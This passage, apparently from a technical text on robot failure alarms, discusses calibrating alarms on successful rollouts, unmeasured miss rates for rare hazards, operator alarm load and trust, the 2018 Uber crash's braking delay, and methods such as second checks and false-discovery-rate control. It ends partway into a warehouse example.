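Calibrating an alarm only on successes limits spurious trips but leaves its probability of failure on demand unknown. An engineer would not accept a shutdown valve just because it rarely closes by mistake. They would also need to know how often it fails to close when needed.

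The international standard IEC 61508 sets four levels of reliability for protective systems. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, even the lowest level requires it to fail on fewer than one demand in ten. The alarm in the worked example fails on eight in ten. It would also have to act far more than once a year. At 150 attempts an hour, 100,000 rollouts take about four weeks of non-stop work, with a hazard every 67 hours on average. For demands this frequent, the standard instead limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

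The comparison is limited because a valve and a learned alarm mostly fail for different reasons. A valve may corrode or stick, and engineers can find such faults by testing it regularly. A learned alarm can miss a hazard even when every part works, and it may miss the same kind of hazard every time. With the fixed camera, the surgical alarm missed every insecure needle grip, and checking that the camera worked would not have revealed the problem.

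A single miss rate for all hazards can therefore mislead in the same way as a pooled detection rate. If half of a robot's hazards are crushed objects and half are collisions, an alarm that catches every collision but no crushing has an overall miss rate of 50%, but its miss rate for crushing is 100%, which is the rate that matters to someone whose fragile goods the robot handles.

### When the unknown miss rate matters most

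Severity comes first. In the worked example, uncertainty about hazards outweighs uncertainty about benign failures if a missed hazard causes a loss of more than 400 units, or 200 times the loss from a missed benign failure. Irreversible harm makes the problem worse because learning from a miss means accepting damage that can't be undone. A developer can measure the miss rate for failures that only waste a cycle by counting misses in ordinary service, but this method is unacceptable when the misses injure people.

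The miss rate also matters more if the alarm is the only protection, or if a company uses it to justify removing a supervisor. Suppose a person watching the robot prevents 90% of both benign and hazardous failures. The alarm also detects about 90% of all failures, but it misses eight of the ten hazards, while the person misses one. A company that compared only the pooled rates could overlook this difference. Replacing the person with the alarm would add 70,000 units of loss. If the company kept both and their misses were independent, fewer than one hazard in 100,000 rollouts would get past both.

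A third danger sign is that hazardous attempts get failure scores similar to those of successes. Drops by the stowing robot are a real example. *Stow* explains that a drop often has the same cause as a harmless failed attempt, such as too little space in the bin. In the harmless case, the robot's force sensors or the position of its gripper reveal the problem, and it keeps hold of the item. In a drop, the robot detects no problem and lets go. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent and slid down the outside, but it was too soft for the robot to detect this.

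Many failures are benign because an existing check detected them in time, while the hazardous ones are those it missed. A detection rate measured on benign failures will therefore overestimate detection of hazardous ones, even when the causes are the same. The risk of overestimating is greatest if the new alarm relies on the same sensors as the existing check.

Damaged items can end up among the successes used for calibration. Amazon's tracking system automatically detects drops and items that the robot failed to pack, but people had to identify damaged items. If a developer relied on the tracking alone, the 244 damaged items and 819 other defects would count as successes. At α = 5%, this mislabelling might do little harm. At α = 0.1%, which the earlier calculation required for 90% precision on a robot that fails 1% of the time, only about 87 apparent successes score above the threshold.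 Even if the score ranked every damaged item highest, the alarm could go off for only 87 of the 244, or 36%.

A change of task or surroundings is the remaining warning sign, because hazards in the new conditions may affect the score differently. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures that alarms detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. On a physical robot, their alarm caught an average of 47.6% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 25.8% on tasks absent from its training, where it was still the best alarm they tested. A random alarm would average at most 20%. Results varied widely from task to task, but a developer who moves such an alarm to a new job can't assume it will detect many failures.

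### When it matters little

For many robots the missing guarantee is a minor problem. If every plausible failure only wastes a cycle, the miss rate affects throughput, and the operator can measure it from the failures that go undetected. The 9,311 attempts in which Amazon's robot kept hold of its item are failures of this kind. Detecting them better might save a few seconds each time, which doesn't require a statistical guarantee.

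Even for a severe hazard, the residual risk may be acceptable with m = 1, either because the hazard is extremely rare or because something independent of the alarm prevents the harm. A fence that keeps people away from the arm, for example, works whether or not the alarm goes off. The developer can then treat the alarm as a way to save time and choose its threshold based on the cost of stops and retries.

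The same applies to an alarm that adds to existing protections, provided nobody relaxes those protections because of it, since its misses then leave people no worse off than before. This condition can lapse gradually. For example, a company may install an alarm as an extra, then assign each supervisor more robots after several quiet months. From then on, the safety case depends partly on the alarm's miss rate, which nobody has measured.

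### What silence means

The odds that a silent rollout fails are the odds before the alarm's verdict multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − f). As shown earlier, if a robot fails 1% of the time, about 99% of silent rollouts succeed even if the alarm detects no failures. Silence from such an alarm very slightly raises the odds of failure, because the alarm removes only successes from the silent group.

The difference between an alarm that detects no failures and a good one is easier to see in the failures they miss. If 1% of rollouts fail and the alarm goes off on 5% of successes, about one in 95 rollouts that raise no alarm is a failure when the alarm detects no failures, compared with one in 940 when it detects 90% of them.

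The absence of an alarm can be even weaker evidence about hazardous failures. In the worked example, it lowers the chance of a benign failure from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 470, but lowers the chance of a hazardous failure only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11,700. A person who learns from experience that silence nearly always means success has learned about benign failures, because hazardous ones are too rare to affect that impression.

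A short accident-free record provides little reassurance. With eight missed hazards per 100,000 rollouts, the robot has a 45% chance of completing 10,000 rollouts without a missed hazard. At 150 rollouts an hour, 10,000 rollouts take nearly three days of continuous work.

A much longer record can put a useful upper limit on h × m, the frequency of missed hazards. After 100,000 rollouts with no missed hazard, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 3 in 100,000. The residual-risk formula needs only this product, so the developer can use the limit without knowing the miss rate. But the record doesn't show whether misses are rare because the alarm is good or because hazards are rare. If the robot later moves to a job where hazards are ten times more common, a blind alarm offers no protection against the increase.

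The record also describes every safeguard that protected people at the time. If the alarm stayed silent in two rollouts and a supervisor stepped in each time to prevent an injury, both rollouts count as missed hazards, even though nobody was hurt. Leaving them out would make the alarm look safer than it is when the company decides whether it still needs the supervisor.

### When stopping is dangerous

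So far we have given each false stop a penalty of one unit and assumed that it harms nobody. For some robots, however, stopping is itself a hazard. A surgical robot that halts halfway through a stitch leaves a needle in the tissue, and a mobile robot that stops in a doorway can block people's escape from a fire.

In the worked example, the alarm stops the robot about 6,700 times and prevents two hazards. If more than one stop in 3,350 causes a hazard of similar severity, the robot is more dangerous with the alarm than without it. If one stop in 1,000 caused such a hazard, the alarm would have to stop the robot fewer than 2,000 times to prevent more hazards than it caused, and 1,802 of its stops are for real failures. The false-alarm rate could then be at most about 0.2%, assuming the alarm still caught the same failures at that setting.

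Guerin and colleagues found this effect with a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. A neural network proposes landing areas free of roads and buildings, and a monitor checks each one more closely and can reject it. If no area is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by whether it rejected unsafe areas, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would come down.

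The difference arose because rejecting a good landing area can leave the drone with no safe option. The first measure did not count such false alarms. Under the second, the monitor sometimes made the outcome worse. Guerin and colleagues tested this on 420 aerial images, most of them artificially degraded, rather than on a flying drone.

For robots like these, the false-alarm limit is also a safety guarantee. If at most 5% of successes trigger an alarm and one stop in 1,000 causes harm, false stops cause harm in at most 5 of every 100,000 successful rollouts on average. Success-only calibration can provide the false-alarm limit as long as conditions stay the same. A safer response to the alarm, such as slowing down or moving to a place where stopping is harmless, would lower the risk from each alarm without raising the threshold.

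## How people and designers respond when most alarms are false

Even a harmless false alarm takes up someone's attention. If a robot completes 1,000 successful tasks a day and its alarm goes off on 5% of them, someone gets 50 needless calls. Over an eight-hour shift, that is about one call every ten minutes from a single robot.

### Alarm load

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Their engineers measure the average number of alarms each operator receives per hour. Dunn and Sands, who chair the International Society of Automation's committee on alarm management standards, give rough limits in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*. Fewer than six alarms an hour is very likely acceptable, about 12 is the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 is very likely too demanding.

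These limits apply to a person, whereas α applies to a rollout, so the load grows with the number of robots. The robot above produces 6.25 false alarms an hour. A person who supervised five of them would get 31. If N robots each make r attempts an hour, the total load, including real alarms, is

alarms per hour = N × r × (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one person supervises ten robots that each make 150 attempts an hour, the speed of the humanoid in the logistics test. If 1% of attempts fail and the alarm detects 90% of failures, the person gets 13.5 real alarms an hour. That exceeds the limit of 12 even without false alarms, so a better alarm wouldn't solve this, and the person would need fewer robots or more reliable ones. If only 0.1% of attempts fail, real alarms drop to 1.35 an hour. To stay within the limit, the false-alarm rate could then be at most about 0.7%. A rate of 5% would produce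 about 75 false alarms an hour.

The process-industry figures are only a starting point. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes a similar target, one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, from a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. But the trade magazine Chemical Engineering notes that validating such targets requires more research on human performance. Dunn and Sands add that the right number depends on how complex the response is. A plant operator can answer many alarms from a desk, while a robot supervisor may have to walk across a warehouse. If each alarm takes two minutes, 30 an hour take up all of the supervisor's time.

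A robot alarm can also sound several times in one rollout if the score keeps crossing the threshold. The calibration limit doesn't prevent this, because it counts each rollout only once. Dunn and Sands call such alarms "chattering" and say that a 60-second delay before an alarm clears turns a cluster of them into a single alarm. On a robot, the software could keep the alarm on until someone responds or the rollout ends.

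### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to take the action that an alarm calls for, and reliance as the tendency to hold off as long as there is no alarm. A supervisor shows compliance by going to the robot when the alarm sounds, and reliance by doing other work until then.

Someone who weighed the odds would base compliance on the alarm's precision and reliance on how often silent rollouts succeed. On a reliable robot, most alarms can be false while nearly all silent rollouts succeed. This person would then hesitate when the alarm sounded and relax when it didn't, which is a bad combination if the robot has a rare hazardous failure.

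In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) described the same base-rate problem in car collision warnings. They added that experience with other technologies confirms that drivers dislike false warnings.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested how false alarms and misses change behaviour. They had 32 students keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge, and press a key when the gauge's reading left a permitted range. The range changed every 30 seconds, and checking the reading against it took some mental arithmetic. The reading went out of range in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm, and the rest had one of three kinds. Those with an imperfect alarm knew which kind of error to expect.

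| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Response time when the alarm was right | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 56% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 100% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The last column measures how well the students told failures from normal readings (higher is better). Students whose alarm often went off falsely did worse on this measure than students with no alarm, although their alarm caught every failure. They were also slower to respond. They eventually acted on 93% of true alarms, so they probably checked the gauge before trusting the alarm, but they still accepted 35% of the false ones.

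False alarms also reduced reliance. This alarm never missed a failure, so the students could have safely ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But in trials with no failure and no alarm, they controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses also reduced reliance, but they did not slow responses to the alarms that did sound. Dixon and colleagues offer one explanation, that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until later, if at all. Frequent false alarms may then make people distrust the whole system.

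False alarms on a robot can be hard to recognise. If the alarm stops the robot, nobody sees whether the attempt would have succeeded, and an early correct alarm may look false because nothing has gone wrong yet. The supervisor may therefore think precision is lower than it is. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms that a driver can't interpret from unnecessary ones, which are set off by a situation that only the software judged dangerous. A robot alarm that goes off when a cup wobbles is unnecessary in this sense, and a supervisor can at least see what caused it.

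The student experiment had only about eight people in each group, and failures were far more common than on a working robot. The poor alarm had a precision of 56%, well above the robot alarm's 15% in the earlier example. A 1.3-second delay would hardly matter when a robot is folding a towel, but it could matter when an object is slipping from the gripper. Simulated drone flights are closer to robot supervision. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes while the pilots flew a mission and used an alarm to monitor the aircraft's systems. As Dixon and colleagues recount, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the system gauges and away from their other tasks, but the study was too small to support strong claims about reliance.

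### Evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect

People at work don't always respond as the students did. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five US control facilities. The alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close, and 47% of them were false. The researchers did not find that facilities with more false alerts had more missed or late responses, or that aircraft came too close more often there. This suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to ignore real ones.

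One likely reason is that the controllers were watching the aircraft anyway. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alert was a second check on their own judgement. A person who supervises ten robots while doing other work can't watch each one as closely, so the alarm may be the only sign that something is wrong.

The controllers' alerts were also fairly precise, with 53% of them real. Other air-traffic warnings are much less precise. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so some alerts that controllers wrongly ignored may have counted as nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers'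 situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system to be false. Those alerts came over 11 months, or about one a day, so an alarm can be almost always wrong without overloading anyone. Controllers showed no cry-wolf effect at 53% precision, but controllers may respond differently at 0.6%.

Some experiments also support accepting more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, concluded that designers can justify more false alarms because alerts that miss events are harmful. With four false alarms for every miss, accuracy and performance on a second task both improved. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), people only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was and kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

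A developer therefore can't look up how people will respond at a given precision. Their response probably depends on whether they can check the robot quickly, what else they are doing and what happens if they ignore a real alarm. The developer can measure it for their own robot if the logs record how long people take to respond to alarms that turn out to be real.

### The 2018 Uber crash

Designers also respond to false alarms, sometimes by delaying the machine's reaction to them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

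The car's software had a feature called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it delayed braking for one second. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the driver could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

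| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and did not predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised an emergency, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
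| 0.02 seconds | The driver took the steering wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The software planned only a gradual slowdown because of a separate design decision. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent a crash, it did not brake up to those limits to lessen the impact.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road, not the delay, as the probable cause. She was distracted by a video she was streaming on her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, and listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight as further factors. The investigators wrote that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, but they criticized the delay for removing protection, especially when combined with the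 decision not to brake to soften a crash. They concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The timeline also shows that the delay was only partly to blame. After first detecting the woman, the software took 4.4 seconds to recognise an emergency, mostly because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. The delay then used up most of the remaining time.

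Uber was relying on a person to respond during that second, but she had come to rely on the car and had spent 34% of her driving time on public roads looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times before the crash. A few months before it, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

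Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking. But it had also changed other parts of the software and lowered its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so its report doesn't show how often the car would have braked needlessly without the delay at the original speed. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This was mainly because the software recognised her and predicted her path much earlier, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of removing the delay either.

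### The effective detection rate

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the response comes in time. When a person has to respond, the effective detection rate is

effective detection rate = d × a

where a is the chance that someone takes the right action in time after a real alarm. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a planning figure in *Control systems*. Engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to act correctly on one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in a hundred may be achievable, but no better.

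If an alarm detects 90% of failures and a = 90%, people stop only 81% of failures. The residual-risk calculation in the previous section should then use a miss rate of 19% instead of 10%. Stopping the robot automatically doesn't avoid this problem if a person can restart it without looking. In that case, a is the chance that the person finds and fixes the fault before restarting the robot.

Lowering the threshold raises d but can reduce a, even if the person trusts every alarm. All the figures in this example are assumed, including the response rates. One person supervises robots that together make 150 attempts an hour and fail 1% of the time. Alarms come at random, each takes two minutes to deal with, and the person handles them in order. If a real alarm sounds while the person is busy with another, help comes too late. The chance of acting in time is therefore the share of the hour when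 the person is free. The table gives results per 10,000 attempts, of which 100 fail.

| Alarm setting | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms per hour | Assumed chance of acting in time | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.1%, d = 50% | 50 | 10 | 0.9 | 97% | 49 |
| f = 1%, d = 80% | 80 | 99 | 2.7 | 91% | 73 |
| f = 5%, d = 90% | 90 | 495 | 8.8 | 71% | 64 |
| f = 10%, d = 95% | 95 | 990 | 16.3 | 46% | 43 |

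Moving from a 1% to a 5% false-alarm rate detects ten more failures but stops nine fewer. The resulting 8.8 alarms an hour is below the process-industry maximum of 12, so meeting that guideline doesn't guarantee a timely response. To stop more than the 73 failures stopped at the 1% rate, the person would need a better than 81% chance of acting in time on each of the 90 detected at the 5% rate. If false alarms also made the person slower or less willing to respond, as they did with the students, the looser settings would do even worse.

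The best setting also depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. If the person could check a robot by camera and deal with the alarm in 30 seconds, the 1%, 5% and 10% settings would stop about 78, 83 and 82 failures, making 5% the best of the four settings.

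## Raising precision without losing the dangerous cases

Most ways of raising precision either miss more failures or delay the response. The examples here use the alarm from earlier sections, which detects 90% of failures and goes off on 5% of successes. The robot fails 1% of the time, so 10,000 rollouts produce 90 real alarms and 495 false ones.

### Lowering α

The simplest change is to lower α and recalculate the threshold from the same successes. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) calls this a natural reaction to too many false alarms and warns that it also suppresses real alarms. The table shows this tradeoff for 10,000 rollouts with a 1% failure rate, using the curve that Podolinsky and colleagues measured on familiar tasks.

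| Change in f | Change in d | False alarms removed | Extra failures missed | False alarms removed per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.1% to 19.2% | 92.1% to 72.9% | 2,663 | 19 | 139 |
| 19.2% to 9.3% | 72.9% to 53.4% | 980 | 20 | 50 |

Each step leads to about 20 more missed failures, but the step from 19.2% to 9.3% removes far fewer false alarms. If one missed failure is as bad as 100 false alarms, the developer should stop at 19.2%. Lowering α is no longer worthwhile once the number in the last column falls below that ratio.

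Römer and colleagues varied the nominal rate from 10% to 1% and found that the lost detections and the avoided false alarms roughly cancelled out, so they concluded that no setting is best. But the scores they used give failures and successes equal weight. An operator who knows how serious each kind of error is can still find a best setting.

Aiming for no false alarms is rarely practical. A result on prediction sets in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) implies that, with a large calibration set, the chance of completing m successes without a false alarm is close to (1 − α)ᵐ. A 95% chance of no false alarms in 1,000 successes therefore requires an α of about 0.005%, which takes at least 19,500 calibration successes.

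### Checking each alarm before acting

A second check can run on just the rollouts that have already set off the alarm. If it confirms 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, 85.5 of the 90 real alarms and 49.5 of the 495 false ones remain. Precision rises from 15% to 63%, while detection falls from 90% to 85.5%.

The check runs on just 585 of the 10,000 rollouts, so it can be slow or expensive. It could use a second camera angle or a large model that reads images and text, or a person could glance at a video feed.

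These figures assume that the check's errors are independent of the alarm's. Successes that set off an alarm often look odd, such as when a robot handles an unusually crumpled towel. A check that uses the same camera might wrongly confirm half of these false alarms, even if it is wrong about only 10% of ordinary successes. Precision would then be 26%. Developers should therefore measure the check's error rates on recorded alarms, not on a random sample of rollouts.

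The check also adds a delay, like the one-second delay in Uber's test car. A slow check works for a robot that can pause safely, but not for one that is about to drop something.

In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates the optimal delay before acting on a signal when few users are hackers. In simulations, a simplified waiting rule did better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of signals. Waiting helps if more evidence arrives before the harm occurs, which is less likely with a slipping object than with a hacker exploring a network.

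The easiest check is whether the failure score stays high. Römer and colleagues add up each score over a sliding window of recent steps. In one comparison, judging each step on its own flagged most of the successful rollouts. Using a window removed many of these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. They suggest longer windows for logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless but a person has to check every false alarm. For surgery, they suggest that earlier warnings may be worth the extra false alarms.

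An operator can test a second check by reviewing the alarms it dismisses. In the example, it dismisses 450 alarms, of which 4.5 are real, or 1%, the same as the robot's overall failure rate. If clearly more than 1% of the dismissed alarms turn out to be failures, the check is discarding too many real alarms.

### Requiring two scores to agree

A developer can also calibrate two scores on successes and sound the alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. The false-alarm rate then can't exceed the smaller α, so two limits of 5% give a combined limit of 5%. If the two scores produced false alarms independently, the limit would fall to the product, 0.25%, but both may rise with the same odd lighting or awkward object. If the alarm sounds when either score exceeds its threshold, the limit is the sum, 10%.

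Römer and colleagues built an alarm called FIPER that requires two scores to agree. One of them, the observation score, measures how unfamiliar the robot's surroundings look. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy the first's outputs on successful rollouts. The second network copies poorly on unfamiliar observations, so the score is the gap between the two outputs.

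FIPER's movement score measures how uncertain the policy is about its next movements. The policy generates between 30 and 256 alternative plans, and the score is their entropy, or how widely they scatter. Entropy is low if the plans form two tight clusters, for example because the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and high if they scatter in many directions.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated and two physical tasks, mostly in altered conditions. The last column below applies the measured rates to a robot that fails 1% of the time.

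| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures detected | False-alarm rate | Precision at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 4.3% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 4.4% |
| Both scores are high | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 2.6% |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 1.6% |
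| Either score is high | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 1.1% |

Requiring agreement removed most of the "either" rule's false alarms. But even with a band or a constant threshold, the false-alarm rate exceeded the nominal rates of 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the altered conditions, which their guarantee doesn't cover. They also trained the observation score on the same rollouts they used for calibration, and suspect that this contributed. FIPER's main results use a separate threshold for each moment, which is the version that has no guarantee.

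FIPER detected the same share of failures as the movement score alone and cut the false-alarm rate from 44% to 35%. About three-quarters of this gain came from one physical task, pushing a chair. The false-alarm rate there fell from 40% to 7%, but the test included only about 13 successes. On the three simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 test rollouts each, the rate fell by only one to three percentage points. The combined alarm also came slightly later, after 30% of the time limit on average instead of 25%.

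There is therefore little evidence that agreement helps, so a developer should test it on their own robot. If requiring agreement barely lowers the false-alarm rate, the two scores are flagging the same successes.

An alarm that requires both scores to be high can't detect more failures than the weaker score would alone. If a policy confidently makes a dangerous movement in unfamiliar surroundings, the observation score may rise while the movement score stays low, and FIPER raises no alarm. Römer and colleagues suggest raising the alarm when either score is high if a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive.

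With three or more scores, the alarm could sound when at least half of them exceed their thresholds. A result by Angelopoulos and colleagues on combining prediction sets implies that this rule's false-alarm rate is at most 2α. They also describe combining the sets first and calibrating afterwards. For two robot scores, this could mean putting them on the same scale, taking the smaller score at each moment and setting a single threshold from the peaks of the combined score. The false-alarm rate would then be close to α instead of well below it, and the alarm would catch more failures because its threshold would be lower.

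### Limiting the share of false alarms

The methods described so far limit how often successes set off the alarm. Someone who reviews alarms may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, introduced earlier for reviewing finished rollouts, limits this share.

It uses the measure of unusualness described earlier, known as a conformal p-value. For a rollout with a given peak score,

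p-value = (1 + number of calibration peaks at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration successes. Suppose an engineer has 199 calibration successes and ten finished rollouts to review, and wants at most 20% of the flagged rollouts to be false alarms on average. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the ten p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Give the k-th p-value a limit of 20% × k/10.
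3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and flag that rollout and every rollout before it.

| Rank k | Calibration peaks at least as high | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 2% | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 4.5% | 4% | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 5.5% | 6% | Yes |
| 4 | 23 | 12% | 8% | No |
| 5 | 41 | 21% | 10% | No |

The other five p-values are all above 30%, so the engineer reviews three rollouts. Rollout 2 is over its own limit, but the procedure still flags it because rollout 3 is within its limit. If all ten rollouts were successes, about 10 × 5.5% = 0.55 of them would have a p-value of 5.5% or less. That is 18% of the three flagged rollouts, which is within the 20% target.

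All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they aren't independent. If the peaks in that set happen to be low, every new rollout looks more unusual. The proof by Bates and colleagues accounts for this dependence. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a standard dataset of space-shuttle readings, with 1,000 calibration examples and a 20% target for the share of alarms that are false. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

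When failures are rare, the procedure may flag nothing. Let q be the target share of false alarms. In the best case, the procedure flags every failure and no successes, so the flagged rollouts make up a share p of the batch and the limit for the last one is qp. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the calibration set needs

n ≥ 1/(qp) − 1

For q = 10% and p = 1%, this is 999 successes. If the score picks out only half the failures, the number roughly doubles.

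With only 199 calibration successes, no p-value can be below 0.5%. In a batch of 1,000 rollouts with q = 10%, at least 50 rollouts would need low p-values before the procedure could flag any. If only ten have failed, it will almost certainly flag nothing, even if all ten scored higher than every calibration success. An empty list therefore isn't evidence that the robot is working well.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that hold for a single calibration set at a chosen confidence level. At 90% confidence, reaching a p-value of 0.1% takes about 4,600 successes instead of 999. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe methods that reuse the same successes for training and calibration, which helps when data are scarce, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

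### Why batches suit review better than stopping

In the small example, the procedure flags rollout 2 only because of rollout 3, which might happen an hour later. A moving robot needs a threshold fixed before the rollout starts.

Online versions of the procedure set the limit for each new rollout using only earlier results, so the alarm can sound as soon as the score is high enough to bring the p-value below that limit. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these versions are more conservative because they can't use later p-values, so they are likely to miss more failures.

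Online methods often assume independent p-values, which a fixed calibration set doesn't provide. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the p-values are independent if each new case joins the calibration set after its own p-value is calculated, as long as all the cases come from the same conditions. This is hard on a robot that stops when the alarm sounds, because stopped rollouts have no known outcome. Leaving them all out removes the highest-scoring successes from the calibration set, so the threshold would fall and false alarms would increase.

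*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives a limit on the share of false alarms in the batch at hand, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits only the average share over many batches. The method uses random numbers to simulate how many successes would fall below each p-value by chance. It then draws a curve that this count stays under at every threshold in, say, 90% of simulations. If the curve allows five false alarms at a threshold that flags 20 rollouts, the engineer can be 90% confident that at most a quarter of those flags are false.

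Because the bound holds at every threshold simultaneously, the engineer can choose one after seeing the results. With Benjamini–Hochberg, raising the target after seeing too few alarms breaks the method's guarantee. In 100 simulated tests with 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 new cases and 10% outliers, the bound held at every threshold 96 times, against a target of 90. Song and colleagues say it can be too cautious at any single threshold. It is probably also less informative for a robot that fails 1% of the time, because a few chance false alarms make up a larger share of a short list of alarms.

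### Matching the response to the risk

If precision is still low after these changes, the developer can choose a response to alarms that is less disruptive when the alarm is false. The table applies the earlier break-even rule to three responses, using invented costs for a robot that sometimes drops harmless items. The saving for slowing down assumes that slowing down leaves enough time to prevent the drop.

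| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Net saving if it is real | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and look again | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 4% |
| Call a person | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 50% |
| Stop and reset the task | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 71% |

At 15% precision, the only worthwhile response to an alarm is to slow down and look again. Once the second check raises precision to 63%, calling a person is worthwhile too, but a full reset still isn't.

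A mild response to an alarm, such as slowing the robot down, can be ineffective without anyone noticing. The operator should therefore compare how often rollouts fail after an alarm with and without the slowdown, for example by skipping it at random when only harmless failures are possible.

### A separate alarm for hazards

Each of these methods can improve the overall figures while missing the hazardous failures. If one failure in 100 is hazardous, a second check could dismiss every hazardous failure and still confirm 95% of real alarms. Requiring two scores to agree misses any hazard that raises only one of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure counts all correct alarms equally, whether the robot dropped a sponge or crushed a hand.

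A developer can avoid this by giving hazards their own alarm, with a score based on what makes the situation dangerous, such as the gripper's force or a person's distance from the arm. If at most a fraction α₁ of successes set off the general alarm and at most α₂ set off the hazard alarm, then at most α₁ + α₂ will set off either one, even if their errors are related. The developer can divide this total between the alarms according to the harm each prevents.

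The hazard alarm will have low precision. If one rollout in 10,000 is hazardous and α₂ is 0.5%, even an alarm that catches every hazard will be right only about 2% of the time. If missing a hazard is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop, the alarm is still worth having at any precision above 0.01%. But a person who sees 49 false alarms for every real one may respond slowly, so the robot should move automatically to a state that is safe for that task, without waiting for a second check. A person can then inspect it before it restarts.

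### A plan for one warehouse cell

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes for 16 hours a day at 150 attempts an hour, or 2,400 a day. It fails on 1% of attempts, or 24 times a day. About one attempt in 10,000 could injure someone, which is roughly one every four days. A fence keeps people out while the arm moves.

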